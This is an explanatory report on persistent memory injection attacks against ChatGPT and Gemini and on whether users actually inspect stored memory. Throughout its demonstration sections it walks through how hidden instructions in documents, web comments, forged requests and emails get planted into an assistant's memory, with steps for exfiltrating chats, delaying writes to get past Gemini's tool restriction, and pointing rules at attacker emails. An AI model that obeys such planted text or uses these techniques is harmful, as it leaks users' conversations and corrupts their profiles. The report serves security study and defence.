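# Persistent memory injection attacks as a test of whether stored AI memory is inspected in practice

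## Stored memory in AI systems and the claim that it can be inspected

Persistent memory is information that an AI system stores outside its model weights and uses in later sessions. The weights are the numbers set by training in a large language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT. On its own, such a model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. Developers add memory so that users do not have to repeat themselves and so that an agent (a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks with some independence) can build on earlier work. Most of this memory is ordinary text, and the usual reason for thinking it safe is that a person can open it, read it and correct it. Memory injection attacks, in which attackers get their own instructions written into the memory, test that assumption because each successful attack leaves behind text that someone could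 have read.

### From the first chat to the second

OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) announced ChatGPT's memory feature on 13 February. A day later, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) described how it worked in a blog post of the same name. He had got the model to print the instructions that OpenAI places at the start of every conversation, which included a tool called "bio". Whatever the model wrote to that tool would appear in its context, the text it works from, in future conversations.

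Suppose a user asks ChatGPT for a dinner idea, mentions that she is vegetarian and asks it to remember that. Along with its reply, the model sends a short message to the memory tool, such as "User is vegetarian", and the software around the model saves that line under her account. Three weeks later, she opens a new chat and asks for help planning the week's meals without mentioning her diet. Before the model processes her question, the software assembles a prompt from OpenAI's standing instructions, the saved line and her new message. The model processes the whole prompt and suggests lentils instead of chicken. Its weights are the same as in the first chat, and the only difference is the prompt, which now contains a line she did not type that day.

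*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reduces any system with stored memory to three parts: a store *S*, a write function *W* that turns the current context into an update of the store, and a retrieval function *R* that takes a query and returns entries from the store. *R* can return everything if the store holds only a few notes, but a larger store needs a search.

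They describe four ways a write can begin. The user may ask for it, as here. The system's standing instructions may tell the model to save whatever seems relevant, in which case a passing remark about tofu might have been enough. The software may summarize a conversation when the context fills up or the session ends. And some agents turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. The user's request determines what is stored in the first case, but in the other three it depends on the model's judgement, and the user may never learn that a write took place.

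### Five kinds of store, and who can open them

The vegetarian note is a *saved memory*, a single stored note about a user that appears as an item in a list the user can open. In ChatGPT the list sits in the personalization settings, where she can delete the note, and Microsoft 365 Copilot has a similar page. Saved memories stay until the user deletes them, according to OpenAI's *How does Reference saved memories work?*

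*Synthesised memory* is harder to see. A background process compiles it from many past chats, and the user sees at most a summary. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes ChatGPT's version, which underwent a large revision in June 2026. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* also covers that revision. Users don't have to ask ChatGPT to remember anything. The process can pick up a user's diet from context, and it can rewrite "you're going to Singapore in July" as a past event once the trip is over. The user can read and correct the summary, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that it may omit details, including some from sources that ChatGPT does not display individually.

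A *session summary* is a digest of a finished conversation that an agent loads into later ones. The operator, the business or developer that runs the agent, is best placed to open the summary because it controls the storage. A customer who talks to the agent can consult a list of summaries only if the operator builds one.

An *instruction file* is a text file of standing rules or notes that an agent reads when it starts work. Coding agents rely on these files. For example, Anthropic's Claude Code uses one named CLAUDE.md, which several copies of the agent can share while they work on a task. Anyone with access to the folder that contains an instruction file can open it in a text editor.

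Last, a *retrieval corpus* is a collection of documents, such as a company handbook, an archive of support tickets, or all of Wikipedia, that a system searches for passages to add to its prompt. Its maintainers can open it, and sometimes the public can too, though it may contain millions of passages. Someone who asks the system a question sees at most the few passages retrieved for the answer.

### Why a stored instruction outlasts its source

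These stores share a weakness that comes from how language models take input. The model receives the user's request and any web page the user has asked about as one run of text, with nothing that firmly separates them. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the term *indirect prompt injection* for attacks that exploit this. The attacker hides instructions in content that an AI system will read, and the system follows them as if its user had given them. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's account, and putting the text on a public page can be enough. Greshake and colleagues found that text invisible to human visitors could still steer Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, when it read the page. Attackers can also hide instructions in emails or in code that other programmers import.

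Without memory, an injection stops affecting the assistant when the conversation ends. The page containing it drops out of the context, and the attacker has to get the assistant to read it again. Greshake and colleagues listed copying the injection into memory as a way to persist across sessions, and in one of their tests a model stored an injection in long-term memory and retrieved it in a new session.

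Suppose the vegetarian user asks for a summary of a recipe page that contains a hidden request to note that she prefers a certain brand of meal kit. If the model complies, it saves that preference in the same list and format as the note she asked for about her diet. Even if the page is taken down the next day, later chats about dinner will still begin with the brand in the prompt. This is *memory poisoning*, which means getting false facts or instructions written into persistent memory or a retrieval corpus. The resulting stored item is a *planted entry*.

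Dash and colleagues point out that an ordinary injection must be in the context each time it is to have an effect, whereas memory poisoning needs only one successful write. They attribute much of the remaining problem to missing safeguards. Agent systems typically have no check between the model's decision to save something and the save itself, and current systems lack a robust way to track where an entry came from. Someone who later reads the store may therefore have no record of an entry's origin, which is often what would reveal that it was planted.

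### The claim and its sources

The inspectability claim holds that people can examine and correct what an AI system stores as text in a way they cannot with what it has learned in its weights. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) made an early version of this claim in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system joined a language model to a searchable copy of Wikipedia. For each question, a retriever selected a few passages, typically five or ten, and the model generated its answer from the question and the passages. They argued that models relying on weights alone cannot easily revise what they know or give much insight into their predictions, whereas with retrieval, "accessed knowledge can be inspected and interpreted". They called the memory human-readable and human-writable because it consisted of raw text.

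Lewis and colleagues tested whether replacing a system's stored documents changes its answers. They built one index from a December 2016 copy of Wikipedia and another from a December 2018 copy, then asked the system about 82 world leaders who had changed between those dates. With the matching index, it answered 70% of the questions correctly for the 2016 leaders and 68% for the 2018 leaders. With the wrong index, the scores fell to 12% for the 2016 leaders and 4% for the 2018 leaders. Replacing the documents changed the answers without retraining, so an attacker who can alter the documents can change the answers too.

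That experiment did not test whether people can inspect the index, because nobody had to find a wrong passage in it. The word "accessed" also makes the claim narrower than later uses of it tend to be. A person can check the few passages behind one answer, which is a much smaller job than vetting the whole store.

By 2026 the contrast between memory in a model's weights and external memory was common in the research literature. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, a survey that draws on 435 works, call memory in weights opaque to audit and external memory inspectable and, in principle, reversible. *Learning to Remember* (2026) similarly describes edited weights and learned memory modules as "difficult to audit and delete".

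Developers of self-improving systems rely most on the contrast between readable memory and model weights. *VeriPhy* (2026) presents an AI critic that improves by revising a readable record while its weights stay fixed, so that "the reviewer inspects readable objects rather than gradients" (gradients are the numerical signals that training uses to adjust weights). In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), an agent named Eko learns by writing notes to its memory, and removing a written technique removes the corresponding skill. This is good evidence that text memory can be reversible, but the researchers knew which note to remove.

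Ding and colleagues also caution that the research they surveyed had put more work into accumulating and retrieving stored state than into governing or recovering it. They describe rollback, the ability to undo a bad write and its consequences, as the rarest capability. The "in principle" in their phrase is therefore a meaningful qualification.

### Could a rule treat text memory more leniently?

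The contrast might come to matter in law. Legislators have begun to draft measures on AI systems that improve themselves. One of them, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), would authorize the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology to make certain assessments. Anyone who drafts such rules has to decide whether an agent that rewrites its own notes is modifying itself.

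Two posts in a series on continual learning, an AI system's ability to keep learning after release, come close to arguing for leniency. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* urges researchers to nudge the field toward agents that resemble Claude Code, whose natural-language memories humans can edit freely. Its companion, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, considers the risks much more severe when updates are inscrutable and can move the agent arbitrarily far from the version its developers evaluated, as weight updates may. It expresses hope that companies will not release agents with such unbounded updates to the general public. Both posts advise researchers and developers, and neither asks for a legal exemption.

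Someone could still argue for regulating memory writes more lightly than weight updates. The argument would start from the reason to regulate self-modification, which is that a system can drift away from what its developers tested in ways no reviewer can read. An agent that only adds notes doesn't change its weights, and *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) accordingly classes external memory and retrieval as partial self-modification, as opposed to the kind in which an agent can rewrite any part of its design. A reviewer can read the notes, delete one, or wipe them all to restore the tested model. A rule could therefore require a fresh evaluation after a weight update but only record-keeping after a memory write.

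Clearing a text store is far simpler than undoing a change to weights, and a rule that covered every saved preference would be absurd. But Ding and colleagues observe that a stored preference can silently set the default arguments of a tool call, and that a cached credential can keep granting access long after the user meant it to lapse. Text is also easy to copy, and *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* concedes that an agent whose learning is stored in files could replicate itself more easily than one whose learning is stored in weights.

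The case for leniency, though, depends mostly on the reviewer. Leniency makes sense if a person reads the notes and catches the bad ones, but readable text shows only that a person could do so.

### Five conditions for inspection

A store is *inspectable in principle* if someone can open and read its content. It is *inspected in practice* when someone does open it, recognises what is wrong and removes it. For that to happen, all of the following have to hold:

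1. Someone can open the whole store.
2. Something prompts that person to look.
3. The person looks.
4. The person recognises the bad entry.
5. Deleting the entry removes it.

A list of saved memories gives users good access to what is stored. Synthesised memory gives them less, because its summary is partial by design. ChatGPT can also display a panel of sources under a response, but OpenAI acknowledges that the panel may not show every factor behind it. The panel is one of the few things in ordinary use that prompt a user to inspect stored memory. Other prompts might be a notice when a memory is written, a strange answer, or an operator's scheduled review.

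A description of the software can't establish whether people actually inspect stored memory. In a February 2026 post on memory poisoning, Microsoft told users where to view and delete what their assistants had stored. It also said that users who suspected something was wrong "wouldn't know how to check or fix it", but gave no figures, so this is a security team's informed opinion.

Users may read an injected entry and still not recognize it as an attack. Dash and colleagues describe one class of attack that uses a plausible statement of fact, with no commands or odd wording, which the agent saves because it appears relevant. The meal-kit note would read like a preference the user had forgotten mentioning.

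Deleting a ChatGPT chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it, and the option "Don't mention this again" leaves the original source in place. To remove information fully, the user has to delete both the saved memory and the chat where it first came up, and clear it from the summary, archived chats, stored files and connected apps wherever it appears. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days, for safety and debugging. A user who deletes a planted memory but leaves the poisoned document in a connected account may not have removed the cause.

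Even if each condition usually holds, all five may hold together in only a minority of cases. If each held in 80% of the cases where the previous ones had held, all five would hold in 0.8⁵ of cases, or about one in three. The 80% figure is invented, and real rates will differ from store to store.

### Dwell time, demonstrations and incidents

In network security, dwell time is how long an intruder spends inside a system before anyone notices. For persistent memory, *dwell time* is the time from when a planted entry is written until the victim or a defender discovers it. A short dwell time may mean that somebody was reading the store, or only that the entry had a conspicuous effect. A long dwell time means that at least one of the five conditions failed, but it does not show which one. Dwell time also differs from how long an entry stays stored, since an entry may remain in a test account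 for a year because nobody wanted to remove it.

A *demonstration* is an attack that researchers carry out on their own accounts or test systems. It can prove that an attacker can plant an entry, that the entry survives into later sessions and that it changes what the system does there. It can also show what a user would have seen on opening the memory page. It can't measure dwell time, the time an entry stays in memory before someone discovers it, because the people with access to the store planted the entry themselves.

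An incident involves a real target who did not know about the attack. Whether anyone inspected the memory can be determined if someone recorded when the entry was stored and when it was discovered. Some evidence falls short of establishing an incident. Microsoft found real companies trying to write themselves into assistants' memories, but its researchers counted links in email traffic, which show attempts and not stored entries. The claim that users and operators rarely check needs a different kind of support, from studies of what people do with their memory settings, logs of who opened a memory store, or dated incident reports.

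## ChatGPT and Gemini: memories planted by web pages and documents

In May 2024, three months after OpenAI announced memory for ChatGPT, the security researcher Johann Rehberger told the company that a shared document could write to that memory. He described his tests in *ChatGPT*, on his blog Embrace The Red. Rehberger and the security companies that followed him published demonstrations, not incidents, but their accounts show much of what would have appeared on a victim's screen.

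Rehberger tried three ways of getting outside text into a chat. First he mentioned a Google Doc from a drive he had connected to ChatGPT. The document listed things to remember, and ChatGPT saved each bullet point as a separate memory that turned up in a new conversation. An uploaded image containing instructions also worked. When he tried a web page, ChatGPT fetched it but didn't call the memory tool, and Rehberger at first suspected a firm rule against saving anything once outside content had entered the chat. Further testing ruled that out. He got web pages to write memories a few times, though unreliably, and concluded that the protection probably lay in how the model handled the text, which a differently worded page could get past.

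He could add dozens of false memories in one go. An injection could also delete everything the user had stored.

OpenAI closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue", not a security vulnerability. Rehberger objected that outside text could now alter a user's profile and, through it, all their future conversations.

### SpAIware, step by step

In June he sent OpenAI a second demonstration, this time of an attack that stole data. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes the attack, which targeted ChatGPT's Mac app and combined memory with an older flaw in how the app displayed images.

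When an app displays an image from the web, it requests the image's address from a server. The address can have extra text on the end, which whoever runs the server can read in its log. If a language model puts a user's conversation in an image address, displaying the image sends the conversation to that person. Rehberger reported this in April 2023. That December, OpenAI introduced url_safe, a check for whether an address is safe to display. But each app had to run the check itself, and at first only the web version did. The iPhone app remained vulnerable, and the Mac and Android apps shipped with the same flaw in 2024.

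On its own, the image trick leaked data only while the injected text was in the conversation. With memory, the attack ran like this:

1. The user has ChatGPT analyse an untrusted document or open an untrusted website.
2. Instructions in that content cause ChatGPT to save a memory, which tells it to send all later chat data to the attacker.
3. The user starts a new chat, and the software loads the planted entry into the prompt along with the genuine ones.
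4. ChatGPT's reply includes an image whose address carries the user's message and the answer. The app requests the image, and the attacker's server logs both.
5. The same thing happens in every chat that follows.

Rehberger added that an attacker could technically use the entry to send ChatGPT new instructions, changing its behavior without planting another memory.

### What the victim could have seen

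The user may see no sign of the attack at the first step. In one of Rehberger's May videos, the instructions were hidden inside a longer document, where someone skimming for the subject could easily have missed them.

Users had the best chance of noticing the attack when the memory was written. At the time, ChatGPT displayed "Memory updated" at the top of any reply in which it had used the memory tool, and clicking the notice showed what had changed. Rehberger called this the primary sign that something unwanted might have happened. A user who had only asked for a summary would have had good reason to click. But the notice was common and usually harmless, because ChatGPT also saved passing remarks that looked useful and, as Rehberger noticed, sometimes called its tools for no apparent reason.

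Rehberger's first version left the image visible in chats after the entry was saved, but the version he published hid it, so those chats looked ordinary. The only remaining evidence was the list of saved memories, which the user could open in the settings at any time. A user who read the list would probably have noticed an instruction to send conversations to a web server, since it ought to look strange among notes on diet and work.

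A victim who found the planted memory would have had a harder time working out how long it had been there. When Rehberger got ChatGPT to print its prompt, each memory had a date next to it, but it was not the date ChatGPT had added the memory, and he couldn't tell what it referred to. The victim therefore could not have used it to work out which conversations had leaked.

### What the September fix closed

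The text on Rehberger's test page stopped working in July 2024, but he found another version that worked. OpenAI fixed the Mac app in version 1.2024.247, released in September, about three months after the June report. Rehberger presented the attack at a security conference on 20 September.

The fix stopped the app from sending data out through images but did nothing about the second step. Rehberger stated explicitly that a website or document could still make ChatGPT store whatever memories its author chose. He does not mention any clean-up of existing memories. An entry planted in July would presumably have remained in the list after the update and could still have influenced answers, though it could no longer have sent chats out through an image.

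OpenAI had received two reports about the same kind of memory write. It rejected the one in which the write produced a false memory and issued a fix for the one in which data left the user's computer. Rehberger doesn't report OpenAI's reasons for treating them differently. The fix protected the confidentiality of chats but left users to check the accuracy of stored memories. Rehberger advised users to review them regularly and delete anything suspicious.

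### Gemini and the write that waits

Google's Gemini keeps a similar list on a page called Saved Info. In late 2024 only paying subscribers had the feature, so Rehberger bought a month's subscription to attack it. He published the results in February 2025 in *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* on Embrace The Red.

Gemini generally didn't use certain sensitive tools while processing untrusted content, and this restriction appeared to cover the memory tool. Rehberger got around it by delaying the write until his next message. He uploaded a document about Albert Einstein that contained hidden instructions and asked for a summary. The instructions made Gemini include a condition in the summary to save certain facts if his next message contained one of a few everyday words. The summary ended by offering to tell him more about Einstein. When he accepted,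 Gemini saved the facts as though he had just asked it to. Saved Info then recorded that Rehberger was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat, and Gemini used the entry when he asked about his age.

This attack gave the victim more to notice than SpAIware had. The condition appeared in the middle of the summary, where anyone who read the whole answer would have come across it. When Gemini saved the facts, it displayed a clear indicator with a link to the Saved Info page. However, the indicator appeared one turn after the summary, once the user had agreed to hear more about Einstein, so someone who saw it might well not have connected it with the uploaded document. Rehberger also expected hidden instructions to become harder to spot as answers grew longer.

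Rehberger reported the attack in December 2024, and Google classed it as an abuse-related risk with low likelihood and low impact. The low likelihood rating is easy to defend, because the victim has to upload a malicious document, miss a strange sentence in the summary, answer with the right word and then ignore the indicator. But Rehberger's post doesn't include Google's reasons, and it mentions the indicator only in his own advice to users. The post therefore doesn't establish whether Google was counting on users to read the indicator when it rated the attack.

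Rehberger accepted that the attack resembled phishing, since it has to keep the user talking, but he thought that was probably not difficult. He also argued that false memories could do one person a lot of harm even if few people were affected. Google left open in its ticket that it might fix the problem later. Rehberger promised to update his post if he heard of a fix, and the post has no such update. Nassi, Cohen and Yair later included long-term memory poisoning in their classification of attacks on Gemini. They credited the demonstration to Rehberger and listed it for completeness, so their work doesn't show whether the attack still works.

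### Tenable's command memories

The security company Tenable found that ChatGPT kept web pages separate from the user's data by using a second model, SearchGPT, to open the pages. SearchGPT had no access to the user's memories, so a malicious page that took control of it would in theory have no valuable data to steal.

Tenable's *HackedGPT* explains that ChatGPT was vulnerable because it read SearchGPT's answers as part of the conversation. Tenable's researchers posted a comment under a blog post, and the comment's text made SearchGPT end its answer with instructions for ChatGPT, which then followed them. An attacker wouldn't need to own a website, since many news sites and blogs accept comments from anyone. The victim would only have to ask for a summary of the article.

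Tenable calls the resulting entries "command memories". In its demonstration, ChatGPT saved a memory that, in effect, the user wanted every response to send private information to the attacker. Genuine memories can have the same form, such as Tenable's example of a note that responses should include emojis, and ChatGPT applies both as standing preferences about how to answer. The researchers extracted the data through links on a site that the url_safe check always trusted.

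The "Memory updated" notice appeared in this demonstration, and Tenable published a screenshot of it. The researchers had also found a display bug that could hide part of an answer from the user. They used it to hide the instructions SearchGPT passed to ChatGPT, but they don't claim that it hid the notice.

OpenAI was slow to respond to Tenable. According to *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, Tenable first asked OpenAI for a security contact on 23 December 2024. OpenAI referred Tenable several times to an outside bug-reporting platform, which Tenable said it could not use. Tenable sent the full report on 30 December and asked for a status update six times between 12 January and 16 March 2025. Its timeline records no answer to those requests.

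The advisory still lists the vulnerability as unpatched, but its last dated entry is from March 2025, so it is weak evidence about the present. In November 2025 Tenable said that it had worked with OpenAI to fix some of its seven findings and that several still applied to ChatGPT 5. Tenable had done most of the research, including the published demonstration of the memory attack, on the older ChatGPT 4o.

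### A forged request in the browser

In October 2025, the browser security company LayerX published a different way to tamper with ChatGPT's memory, using cross-site request forgery, a much older kind of attack on websites. A user who is logged in to ChatGPT clicks a malicious link, and the page that opens makes her browser send a request to ChatGPT. The browser automatically attaches her login credentials, so ChatGPT's servers accept the request as hers. In LayerX's demonstration, the forged request added hidden instructions to her ChatGPT memory. The instructions applied on every browser and device where she used the account, so a click at home could affect her work computer.

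In LayerX's example, a user asks ChatGPT to write a program. Because of the planted memory, ChatGPT adds a line that fetches more code from the attacker's server and tries to run it.

LayerX says that the write happens without the user's knowledge. It doesn't mention a "Memory updated" notice, and it withheld the technical details to prevent copying, so outsiders can't tell whether a notice appeared or how the entry looked in the saved list. ChatGPT may not have produced a reply for a notice to accompany. The user might have noticed something later, because LayerX found that ChatGPT sometimes blocked the harmful request or attached a mild warning to the code, although the warning in its published example was easy to miss. LayerX makes a stronger claim in The Hacker News' *New ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2025), where it says that ordinary prompts could trigger harmful actions "without tripping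 meaningful safeguards".

The attack affected ChatGPT users on any browser, but LayerX considered it most dangerous on Atlas, OpenAI's own browser, which keeps users logged in to ChatGPT by default. LayerX tested Atlas against 103 malicious pages and attacks taken from the open web, and 97 got through. Atlas stopped 5.8%, compared with 47% for Chrome and 53% for Edge. Those figures measure how well each browser blocks malicious pages. LayerX did not publish how often such a page, once open, succeeds in writing to memory.

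LayerX reported the flaw to OpenAI, and its account records no fix.

### ZombieAgent and the entry that points elsewhere

By autumn 2025, OpenAI had added two restrictions related to memory. Once ChatGPT had used Connectors, the feature that links it to services such as Gmail, in a chat, it could no longer use memory in that chat. ChatGPT also would not open web addresses that an attacker had supplied through a memory. The first restriction resembled Rehberger's May 2024 recommendation to stop automatic tool use once untrusted data had entered a chat.

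Zvika Babo, a researcher at the security company Radware, found gaps in both. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes an attack in which the victim gives ChatGPT a file shared by the attacker, and instructions in the file add two rules to ChatGPT's memory. Under one rule, whenever the user sends a message, ChatGPT must read an email from the attacker with a particular subject line and do what it says. Under the other, ChatGPT must save any sensitive information the user shares. OpenAI's restriction didn't cover chats that consulted memory first and used Gmail afterwards, so once the victim had shared the file a single time, ChatGPT carried out the attacker's task before answering each question.

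SpAIware's memory entry contained instructions for ChatGPT on what to steal and where to send it. The first ZombieAgent rule only refers to an email, which contains the harmful instructions. A user who opened the list of saved memories could read the whole rule and still not know what ChatGPT would do next, because those instructions were in her inbox, and the attacker could presumably change them by sending another message. The second rule sounds like something a user might have asked for.

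Radware also altered a stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice. The user would be best placed to notice the error if she checked the stored history.

Radware doesn't mention a notice in its account. It reports that an improved version of the attack succeeded 100% of the time, but doesn't give the number of attempts or make clear whether the figure refers to planting the rules or stealing data. BugCrowd, where Babo submitted his report, reproduced the attack within four days. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December 2025, 81 days after his first message, but Radware doesn't explain what the fix changed. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* dates the public report to 8 January 2026, after OpenAI had closed the route Radware used.

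### Stronger checks on what leaves

Most of the defences that OpenAI has publicly described deal with data leaving ChatGPT. Under the current rule, described in OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), ChatGPT can load a web address automatically only if an independent index of the public web already contains it. An address that the model has just built from a private conversation shouldn't be in that index. If an address isn't in the index, ChatGPT either looks for another site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation. OpenAI applies the same mechanism to navigation in Atlas.

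In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger considers the new rule a significant improvement. He thinks it makes attacks more complex to carry out, although small leaks remain possible. He is unsure whether every team at OpenAI will apply the check, since the Mac and iPhone apps had gone without the earlier one. He points out that OpenAI doesn't claim the new rule stops indirect prompt injection. OpenAI likewise says that the safeguard doesn't guarantee that a page is free of harmful instructions, and that the company relies on other layers of defense, including monitoring and training the model to resist such instructions.

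OpenAI also offers Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people who handle very sensitive information. It restricts connections to outside services and limits or disables features such as live browsing, which should also reduce how much untrusted text reaches ChatGPT. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that Check Point Research bypassed it using pop-up windows and OpenAI then patched the flaw.

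These checks could help a user discover an entry already planted in her memory, or keep it hidden from her. If ChatGPT warns her during an unrelated chat that a link may contain part of the conversation, she might check her memory settings. If it tries another site without telling her, the entry stays in memory unnoticed.

### Would regular review have caught them?

Rehberger advises users of both assistants to "review your memories regularly." How much this protects them depends first on how soon a review follows the attack. If a user reads her list every 30 days and an attacker is equally likely to plant an entry on any of them, the entry will have been in place for 15 days on average when she next looks, and for almost 30 at most. If she starts five chats a day, SpAIware will have sent the attacker about 75 of them in those 15 days. These numbers are invented, but the average delay is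 always half the interval between reviews. If a user had clicked on the "Memory updated" notice and deleted the entry straight away, the attacker would have received none of her later chats.

The harm caused by the delay depends on the attack. Gemini's false facts could distort some answers until the user deleted them. Deleting the SpAIware entry or a command memory would stop the leak but would not recover data already leaked. LayerX's attack might do its damage the first time the user asked for a program and ran it, so even a weekly review could come too late.

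A reviewer would probably have recognized SpAIware's planted memories most easily and ZombieAgent's least easily. Rehberger planted absurd facts in Gemini for his demonstration, but a real attacker could choose believable ones. ZombieAgent's second rule causes ChatGPT to save new memories, which would look genuine because they contain true information that the user shared. Deleting the two rules leaves those memories in place and the attacker's email in the inbox. In a separate test, Radware showed that a malicious email could take effect without any planted memory when the user asked ChatGPT to do something in Gmail.

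Reviewing saved memories also does not show which ones have been deleted. Rehberger showed that an injection could erase memories. A user would easily notice an empty list but would need to remember the old list well to notice one missing entry. OpenAI now offers a version history for saved memories on some plans and platforms, which could help.

The advice dates from a time when ChatGPT's memory was mainly a list. Since April 2025, OpenAI has also let ChatGPT draw on past chats outside that list, through synthesised memory. Rehberger, Tenable and Radware don't report testing whether synthesised memory would pick up an attacker's text from an old conversation. If it did, the user would have only the partial summary to review. Some users can switch back to the older list of individual items. OpenAI's current help page on memory explains how to review and correct what ChatGPT remembers, but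 doesn't mention a notice when a memory is saved. The notice may still appear, but the page no longer directs users to the sign Rehberger thought most useful.

His 2024 suggestion that users start temporary chats, which did not use memory at the time, is also out of date. Temporary chats still don't create memories, but they can now use existing ones. A user who wants to keep a possible planted entry out of the conversation has to select "Unpersonalized" before starting the chat.

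Rehberger also advised developers to ask the user for confirmation before saving a new memory. Users could then check each entry before it did any harm, without having to remember to open a settings page. This would still depend on users reading what they approve, and they may not. OpenAI wrote in its post on link safety that it avoided stricter rules partly because frequent warnings can train people to click through them without thinking.

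## Do users look at what their assistants have stored?

Reviewing stored memories works as a defense only if users know the list exists, open it from time to time and can tell which notes do not belong. Researchers have some evidence on each point. Some have studied real memories from ChatGPT users who donated their histories, which are the kind of entries a planted one would have to blend in with. Others have interviewed or observed users to learn whether they open the list.

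### What an ordinary list contains

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Dash, Das and colleagues (2026) used that right to study ChatGPT's memory in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, a separate paper from Dash, Ge and colleagues' work on memory poisoning. Eighty regular users, nearly all in Europe or the United States, requested their ChatGPT histories and donated them. The researchers searched the histories for messages to ChatGPT's memory tool and found 2,050 memories belonging to 65 of the 80 users.

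For each memory, the researchers checked the user's preceding message for words such as "remember", "save" or "add to memory". Only 84 messages, or 4%, contained one, so ChatGPT wrote the other 96% of memories without a request that the search could detect. The search may have missed some requests, because the paper's example words are English and 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages. It may also have counted messages that used a word like "store" in another sense.

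Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, found an even smaller share of requests in a larger collection of 12,112 memories from 766 users, including people in India, Brazil and Pakistan. GPT-5 labelled every memory, and only 0.6% showed any sign that the user had asked for it. Garimella calls this a first pass, done in a few hours, and warns that the results may not be fully correct. Garimella also doesn't say whether GPT-5 was given the conversation around each memory. If it was given only the memory, it would have missed any request that the wording didn't show.

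The gap between 4% and 0.6% makes little difference to someone trying to spot a planted entry. In Dash, Das and colleagues' sample, the average user with any memories had about 32 and had asked for one or two of them. If an attacker adds one more and the user checks the list for notes she never requested, she will find the planted entry along with about 30 genuine ones. She should therefore expect to see unfamiliar notes even without an attack.

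A user would do better to ask whether she ever told ChatGPT what the memory records. This check may be harder than the abstract of *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* suggests. The abstract reports that 84% of memories are directly grounded in the user's context, but that figure appears to be the average share of a memory's words found anywhere in the user's history, not the share of memories that are grounded. That history included ChatGPT's own earlier memories. When the researchers compared each memory only with the message that triggered it, the average overlap fell to 47%.

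In a second test from the same study, GPT-4o rated how well the user's history supported each memory. It classed 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Two of the researchers rated a sample of 50 themselves and mostly agreed with GPT-4o. At those rates, about three notes on a list of 32 would have little or no visible basis in what the user wrote. That is far fewer false alarms than 30, but the check only works if she can remember months of conversations.

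Some of the "unsupported" memories also had an innocent source that GPT-4o did not have access to. In one case, a user uploaded a file and asked for a cover letter, and ChatGPT saved the user's name. Rehberger used uploaded files, among other routes, to plant false memories. A user who finds a memory she is sure she never typed therefore can't conclude that an attacker planted it.

Oddness is also not much of a guide to whether a memory is genuine. One genuine memory in the study reads "User describes their hair as looking like a basket of bananas." Another records that a user has removed the Senate's power to dissolve the House "in their model". When a user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT noted that the user liked Nirvana, which is probably true but which the user hadn't said.

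A planted preference for one brand of meal kit, or a planted rule about how ChatGPT should answer, would look like some of the most common kinds of memory. Dash, Das and colleagues found psychological information in 52% of memories. Of those, 73% (about 38% of all memories) recorded a desire, a category that includes preferences, wishes and goals. Garimella found that roughly 65% of memories were mundane and recorded only things like current projects, tastes and working habits, such as a wish for short replies in bullet points.

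Most of the lists are short enough to read. Garimella's users averaged 16 memories each, and about a quarter had only one or two. Users also had good reasons to look. Two memories in Garimella's collection contained working credentials copied word for word, and 35% of the participants in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* had health information stored. But both studies examined what ChatGPT had written, and neither reports how often users opened their lists or deleted anything.

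### How many people open it

In *Ghost of the past*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) come closest to measuring how many users look. They interviewed 40 people on a Chinese campus, 39 of whom had used ChatGPT. Thirty-five said they had never clicked on the panel for managing memories. Of the five who had, three deleted everything and two kept everything.

So none of the five went through the notes and deleted particular ones. Deleting everything would remove a planted entry, but the user would never learn it had been there, so she would have no reason to distrust the document it came from or to wonder which of her conversations had leaked.

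Five in 40 is 12.5%, but that figure is uncertain. The interviewees were describing their own past behaviour, and the researchers found some of them through other interviewees. Even if the sample had been random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 26%. OpenAI dates the launch of saved memories to April 2024, so the interviewees had had a few months at most to find the panel, and some may have had nothing stored. However, the 12.5% includes anyone who had ever clicked on the panel, so the regular review that Rehberger recommended must have been rarer still.

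Later interviews help explain why people don't look. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation), Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 Chinese users, mostly young students, about ChatGPT's memory. Some thought that memory lasted only for one chat. One was unsure whether ChatGPT had a memory function, and another, who worked in AI research, had never used it. A participant who had switched memory on "never opened the management interface".

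A victim who believes that memory ends with the chat may try the wrong remedy. Some interviewees started a new chat when ChatGPT got stuck on a bad instruction, because they expected this to clear its context. But a new chat would load a planted memory entry again, and the strange behaviour would continue. The user would have no reason to look for a list of stored memories, because she wouldn't know that one existed.

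The two sets of interviews share a lead author and drew on similar groups of young, educated people in one country, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be. Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026), in *AI Never Forgets*, interviewed 20 ChatGPT users from more diverse backgrounds. Most were unpleasantly surprised (a "negative expectancy violation", in the paper's terms) when they learned what ChatGPT remembered about them. People who had been reading their stored memories would have been less surprised. But the result is also evidence against treating surprise as a sign of an injected memory, since the memories that upset these users were presumably genuine.

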